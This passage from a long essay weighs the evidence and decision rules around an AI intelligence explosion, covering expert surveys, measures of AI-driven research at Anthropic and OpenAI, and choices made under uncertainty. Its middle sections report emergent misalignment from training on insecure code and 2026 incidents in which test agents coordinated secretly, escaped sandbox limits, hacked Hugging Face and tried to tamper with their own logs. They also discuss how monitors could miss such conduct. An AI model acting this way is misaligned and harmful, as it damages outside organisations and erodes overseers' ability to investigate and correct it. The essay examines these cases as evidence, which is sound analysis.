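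They disagreed about how to get from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. Most of those at leading companies saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while several academics thought AI would first need a breakthrough, especially in coming up with original ideas. Others thought producing ideas was easy and the hard part was recognising the good ones, which even experienced people do badly.

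Field and colleagues attribute this split partly to where people work. Academics described a culture in which scepticism is a sign of competence, and one PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. But people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have to impress investors. A researcher's workplace therefore explains part of their opinion but does not show whether that opinion is correct.

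The figure of 20 out of 25 does not describe AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, workshops on related subjects, and personal contacts, some from a programme that trains AI safety researchers. People who had never thought about the subject had little chance of being included. One participant doubted that most AI researchers think about it.

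The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion for participants as growth in AI abilities "beyond our comprehension". Anyone who accepted this definition had already accepted something close to premise 3. So when one company researcher called the singularity an "event horizon" and said he could not see past it, his answer was not independent evidence that people could not foresee the outcome.

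### Surveys of thousands

AI Impacts asked much larger groups nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

In one question, survey respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2023, about three in ten respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, about a quarter gave it roughly even odds, and nearly half thought it unlikely.

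The best-known survey question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports results from the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

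The median estimate of the danger doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but a small change in opinion could have caused this. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median could have stayed at 5%.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause it. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, although the second outcome is one way the first could happen and so cannot be more probable. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

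The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years after the latest date for tasks. The two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks, and the researchers do not know exactly why they differ so much. I would not rely on either date, though the move towards earlier ones probably reflects a real change of opinion.

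AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If half of such a sample believes something and we know nothing about the 90% who did not reply, the true share could be anywhere between 5% and 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, because people who reply are usually not that different from the rest, but we cannot tell from the replies how different they are. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The survey probably includes too few researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because these companies now publish less at these conferences. In the interviews, their researchers were the most convinced of a clear path.

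### What a median of 2050 means

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

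Those dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when it would happen, on the assumption that it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065. Multiplying these by 80% removes the assumption and gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

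An intelligence explosion requires only AI that is good at AI research, so the forecast is compatible with one in the 2030s or with no explosion.

The way the Forecasting Research Institute asks its questions has caused trouble before. An earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best description when the time came. This is not the same as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happened would answer 20% even if she thought rapid progress was impossible. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

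### Whether new evidence could settle the argument

The disagreement over an intelligence explosion may take longer to settle than disagreements about next year's test scores. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop for researchers, officials and forecasters on AI that does AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process in four different ways. Three of these match cases from the models of the feedback loop: progress explodes, it levels off, or the tasks that AI cannot do hold it back. In the fourth, whenever AI takes over one task, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do.

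All four pictures begin with companies using AI for a growing share of their research, which they were already doing. More evidence of this therefore does not favour one picture over another.

Toner and colleagues add that both sides can explain away evidence against them. For example, the best models at the time were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect developers to fix it soon. If AI does automate a task, a sceptic can reply that the task must have been an easy one. AI successfully carrying out research programmes it had proposed itself would in principle be good evidence, but Toner and colleagues warn that this might not happen until shortly before full automation.

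The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing. Most expected the use of AI in AI research to keep growing. The participants also wanted companies to disclose more, such as how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a roughly 60% chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at 30% for 2027. He argues that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, in which researchers scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI can already do much of this. He gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way.

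Clark works for a company that benefits from high expectations of AI, but he also thinks that if no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, this will reveal a fundamental flaw in the current approach that people will have to fix. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly said in October 2025 that his company aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail.

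Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that training language models on text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they do not learn how the physical world works. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Their doubts mostly concern premise 1, so someone could share them and still think that an actual intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Clark partly agrees with them, since he accepts that a missing ingredient could stop progress, but he thinks AI can get by with little of it. The next few years should help to show whether he is right.

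### Putting a number on catastrophe

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the same week Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A forecaster writing in the newsletter Telling the Future doubts Hubinger's figure but still calls this a dangerous moment, because nobody is prepared for large numbers of intelligent agents.

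Some people who have worked at AI companies give even higher estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that mainly those with something to say agreed to appear.

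The Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050, and their answers varied widely. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought far too little is known to give a number.

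The meaning of "catastrophe" varies as much as the numbers. A panel of 272 experts assembled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel counted any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or severely damaged democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The same article cites a figure of about 3% for extinction from AI this century, which was the experts' median in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

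None of these numbers comes from counting past cases, and a person who says 10% may have no way of distinguishing it from 3% or 30%. They are useful mainly as summaries of how worried particular people are. That worry is common, and not only among campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

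### What disagreement can show

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts would therefore still be quite uncertain even if they agreed with each other.

Disagreement is evidence that people do not know the answer now, but not that nobody can know it. Two doctors may disagree about a patient's illness until the blood test comes back. People can also agree and be wrong, as both groups in the 2022 tournament were when they thought an early olympiad gold was unlikely.

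Disagreement about the future does not make it dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These answers are compatible with fears about extinction. Someone who gives AI an 85% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of ending humanity would answer "positive" to this survey and "10%" to a question about extinction risk. Whether that person should want an intelligence explosion depends on how bad extinction would be and on what could reduce its probability.

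## What measurements and incidents in today's AI systems show

Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over AI research, but AI companies have begun to measure how much of it AI already does. In 2026 some of these companies also discovered that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The measurements are evidence about premise 1, that AI improves AI ever faster. The break-ins are evidence about premises 3 and 4, because we can ask whether the developers expected them and how much harm resulted.

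### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published several measures of Claude's part in its work during 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | software that traces authorship |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude models reading company records |
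| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | a Claude model |

Anthropic bases its code figure on the lines that go into its production software. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing software misses some of Claude's lines and because ordinary programs, not people, generate some of the rest. But an engineer can decide that a feature is worth building, describe it in a sentence and check the result without contributing any lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

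The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find the problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research, but reached AL5 in none of it.

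Anthropic had its own models rate the work from records such as Slack messages, so the index is too high if Claude tends to overrate Claude's contribution. The index also depends on where the line between two levels falls. Suppose Claude does 70% of the steps in each of a thousand tasks, and a rater requires 75% for "leads". The index would be zero. A slightly better model that did 80% of the steps would raise it to 100%, although AI had taken over only another tenth of the work. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore good evidence that Claude does more than it did, but not that it does 26 times as much.

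OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the company's priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need supervision too, but the agents worked less independently than the word "automated" suggests.

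### Research with and without a score

AI agents do best when they can measure their progress with a number. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

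In April 2026 Anthropic also published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

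*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a score. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model has learned to handle.

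The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to rented chips for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors found that the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early attempts, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and quickly gave up on those that failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. A built-in AI reviewer did not accept any draft in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with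 more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. This time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The experiment is therefore evidence about some of the best models available in mid-2026, but it doesn't show what later models will be unable to do.

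Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude. It showed several models the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the answer from Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

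How much this weakness matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic and its co-founder Jack Clark think most progress comes from unglamorous engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies requires open-ended research. If companies can score most of the improvements they need, the agents' poor judgement will slow them down very little.

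### Whether the models are improving faster

AI could do most of a company's research without speeding up progress, for instance if the remaining work took people as long as before. Evidence for premise 1 must therefore cover the speed of progress as well as AI's share of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

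In a May review of an earlier version of that report, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

METR then measured the pace itself in its eleven-week study at Anthropic, published in November, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called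 this figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

In informal polls in October, employees reported far larger gains, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The weak-link formula shows how both figures could be right. If AI did about half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

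People's attention seems to be one part of the work that has not sped up. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises. By August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

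A company could speed up research by letting AI agents proceed without waiting for human approval, but this would reduce human oversight. Anthropic's engineers already can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude now reviews every proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot's website.

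The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and that progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period.

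Epoch AI, which tests models independently, had seen no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to IFP, an American innovation policy think tank. This may be because Epoch can test only released models. METR's figure includes three internal models that Anthropic trained between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, had been 1.7. So the evidence for the fastest progress comes from systems that outsiders cannot examine, and Anthropic removed most of the informative evidence from the study that reports it.

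Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi, reads the study as a sign that fully autonomous self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But this extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion.

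I think the evidence supports a modest version of premise 1. AI very probably speeds up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps to around twice the old pace. That counts as an intelligence explosion only under a loose definition. Nobody has yet shown that the acceleration sustains itself, and Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggested that in mid-2026 it did not.

### A claim from 2025, a year later

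In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the information systems researcher Mohamed El Louadi found no signs of an intelligence explosion as of the end of November 2025, and concluded that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. In the experiments El Louadi reviewed, systems improved slightly for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and people had devised every major advance of the previous three years.

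His claim about autonomous self-improvement still held in late 2026. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not rescue a failing project. But the claim doesn't cover people and AI together improving AI faster than people did before, which seems to be happening. An intelligence explosion could start with this joint work and only later continue without people.

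El Louadi also argued that progress was getting more expensive, as one would expect of ordinary engineering. By his figures, yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Spending did rise sharply, but MMLU is a poor measure of the return because scores cannot exceed 100. A model that goes from 90 to 93.6 eliminates more than a third of its remaining errors, which may be a larger achievement than going from 50 to 66.

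He placed the misalignment of superintelligent AI among dangers with no observed instances, and described the known faults of AI systems as ordinary technical problems. He was right on the first point, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. It is harder to say after 2026 whether the faults of present systems are ordinary technical problems.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An experiment from early 2025 is one of the clearest cases of an AI system surprising experts. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, someone asks for code, and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw.

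Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or recommended something dangerous to a person who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The researchers had picked the eight questions, and the rate was lower on a larger set. But GPT-4.1, a later model, gave bad answers to the eight questions about half the time after the same training.

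They called the effect emergent misalignment. To find the cause, they trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the person asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy didn't become malicious, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on examples in which the assistant harms someone who trusts it, as if the model learned what sort of character would give such a reply.

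Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find each result on a long list that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence for premise 3 than a wrong guess about a test score, because the experts misjudged what kind of behaviour the training would produce. The experiment took place in a laboratory and harmed nobody.

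Later in 2025, a team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside models that showed this effect. The pattern corresponded to a malicious character, and the team showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely undid the damage. One of the AI agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues added a small finding, that training a model only on the style of a misaligned system did not make it misbehave broadly. In this case, once people knew about the unexpected behavior, they could explain and reverse it within months.

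An intelligence explosion could make such effects harder to notice, because AI systems would produce much of the training data for their successors, and people would read less of it. An overseer who found a few flaws in some code would normally check the rest of the code, not how the model answers questions about ruling the world.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack. It had about 1,200 agents work on test problems, each supposedly in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. IFP adds that they had taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

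The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a report, as did METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim had been to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

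OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and researchers have known for many years that AI systems will exploit a flaw in a test if this raises their score. Someone who knew only this could have predicted that some agents would try to cheat. Their methods would have been much harder to predict. Agents meant to work alone organised themselves, more than half took part, and they attacked and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

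The incident also weakens the hope that many AI systems would be as predictable as a market of independent customers. The 1,200 agents ran on the same few models and could read each other's messages, so their unusual choices did not cancel out.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking ability that its staff had set up wrongly. The earliest incident was in April. In one case, a harmful program that a model had released ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and the British government's AI Security Institute also reported one. IFP describes the Anthropic and British cases as similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less complex.

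Anthropic responded by suspending outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Despite OpenAI's new precautions, on 20 September an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority.

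In this last case, unlike the others, OpenAI found the problem before anyone outside the company had used the model. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it knew the model sometimes exceeded its authority, and it did not need to know what the model would do in any particular situation.

### Warnings or engineering faults

Some people regard the incidents of 2026 as engineering faults that companies can correct. The worst began in tests that invited the systems to hack, with barriers that proved weak. No one died, and the known damage was small compared with that of major criminal attacks. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents did and why, so developers now know which barriers to strengthen. Engineers have made boilers and aircraft much safer by studying failures in this way.

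Companies also watch their agents more closely than outsiders might assume. Mint reports that on Anthropic's main internal platform, a monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitor let through, but they suggest that blocking actions has become routine.

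Some of the surprises are good. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Seven of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to manipulate their statistics or report only the convenient ones. Instead, the agents began with claims that would have been easy to promote and abandoned them when the experiments failed. Agents helping with part of the work misreported or invented a result five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Most of the co-authors also wrongly expected technical errors to bring the agents to a halt.

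People who see the incidents as warnings point to delays in discovering and disclosing them. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some of Anthropic's cases stayed undisclosed for about three months. The OpenAI agents also tried to alter their records, which investigators need to work out what went wrong. If more capable agents succeeded, an investigation might reach the wrong conclusion or never begin. Other incidents may also have gone unnoticed.

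Human attention is limited here as well. Anthropic has another system that reviews its agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems review these and pass about 50, or one in 2,000, to people. This depends on the AI reviewers choosing the right 50, which they will fail to do if they share the blind spots of the agents they are checking. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing power on safety work in one sample week in July. IFP argues that significant harm becomes more likely if automated research improves models much faster than companies improve their monitoring.

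Both sides can accept the same facts, because they disagree mainly about whether people will correct problems as fast as AI advances. OpenAI, METR and Redwood took just over six weeks from the end of the attack to publish what had happened. If AI progressed ten times as fast and the investigation took as long, models would advance by more than a year's worth of today's progress before the findings came out, and the lessons might apply to systems the company had already replaced. AI could also speed up the investigation, for example by reading those 70,000 messages in hours. But people would then have to trust the AI systems that did the reading, which might be closely related to the ones under investigation.

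## How to decide when the outcome cannot be foreseen

A government that cannot foresee what an intelligence explosion would bring still has to choose whether to allow, slow or try to prevent one. Not knowing the outcome can affect which choice is best, even though it is not evidence of harm.

### Rules for choosing

The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, or average result. Suppose going ahead with a technology has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected value is 90 − 100 = −10. Not going ahead yields 0, so it is slightly better.

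This rule requires probabilities. With these gains and losses, going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The expected value is +67 if the chance is 3% and −230 if it is 30%. Someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 3% or 30% cannot use the rule to choose, and most experts who estimate the risk from AI may be in this position.

Maximin is a rule that doesn't require probabilities: choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here, that means not going ahead, because 0 is better than −1,000. Its weakness is that it ignores all the other possible results and how likely the worst one is. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so under maximin she has to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

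The precautionary principle is a looser idea from environmental policy. Roughly, people should guard against a serious threat even before they have proof of it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make it precise in 2006, borrowing from John Rawls. He argued that it is reasonable to follow maximin when:

- people have no reliable information about the probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
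- the other options could have unacceptable results.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody has to guard against every disaster they can imagine. The woman in New York may fly, because she knows that crashes are rare and she cares about the better job.

An intelligence explosion fits some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction or a permanent loss of control would be unacceptable. But many people care a great deal about the possible gains. A comfortable 30-year-old might be content with the world as it is, while someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would not be. The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, but a world without advanced AI might still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

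The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong forms of the precautionary principle on similar grounds. He argued that they rule out delay as well as action, because both carry risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until she is sure it is safe may prevent some deaths, but patients the drug would have saved will die. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice because they overlook some of the risks. His objection does not defeat Gardiner's narrower version, and he later defended special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. But it does mean that pointing out the risks of continuing AI research is not enough to justify slowing it.

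### What waiting is worth

These rules cover only the choice between going ahead and never going ahead, but a third option is to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on a wild area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Developers who wait can still build later, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information is on its way, the chance to use it is a reason to delay, even for someone who cares only about the average result. This benefit of waiting is a form of option value.

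In the example above, suppose that waiting always subtracts 5 from the result, and that after the wait people know whether going ahead would bring the gain or the loss. They go ahead in the good case, which has a 90% chance, and stop in the bad one. The average result is 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | −10 |
| Never go ahead | 0 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then decide | 85 |
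| Wait, learn nothing, then stop | −5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | −15 |

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it brings is imperfect. Engineers might, for example, use the time to develop a test that every safe system passes but that detects only some of the dangerous ones. If the test detects more than 15% of dangerous systems, waiting for it and going ahead only if the system passes is better than never going ahead. A test that detected half of them would bring the average to 35.

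Waiting can also be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer, even if it brings no new information. If the delay cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, going ahead afterwards would be worth 95 − 50 − 5 = 40.

Option value depends on the disaster being irreversible. If people could undo the damage, with a total loss of 20 instead of 1,000, going ahead at once would be worth 90 − 2 = 88. That is more than they would get by waiting, even for perfect information, and they would learn by trying. So the case for delay depends on the claim that some results of an intelligence explosion, such as a loss of control, would be permanent.

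Delaying an intelligence explosion is useful only if the time brings knowledge or better safeguards. Vinge came close to holding that the outcome is unknowable in principle. If it is, pausing for a year or two to study the question would be pointless. People who believe this should argue either for going ahead now or for never doing so, unless they expect safeguards to improve anyway.

Most people who want a delay need only claim that the outcome is unpredictable at present. They also don't have to learn what the world would look like after an intelligence explosion. Knowing whether a particular system hides its mistakes, or whether its operators can still switch it off, would help a great deal. Researchers have learned some of these things quickly. For example, they explained and largely reversed emergent misalignment within months.

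### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies many models of the feedback loop, estimates how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting. He considers an AI system that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. They have to decide how many years to run it.

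Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American consumption is about $40,000 per person, and the figures that economists use for the value of saving a life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly 6 years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile if

chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

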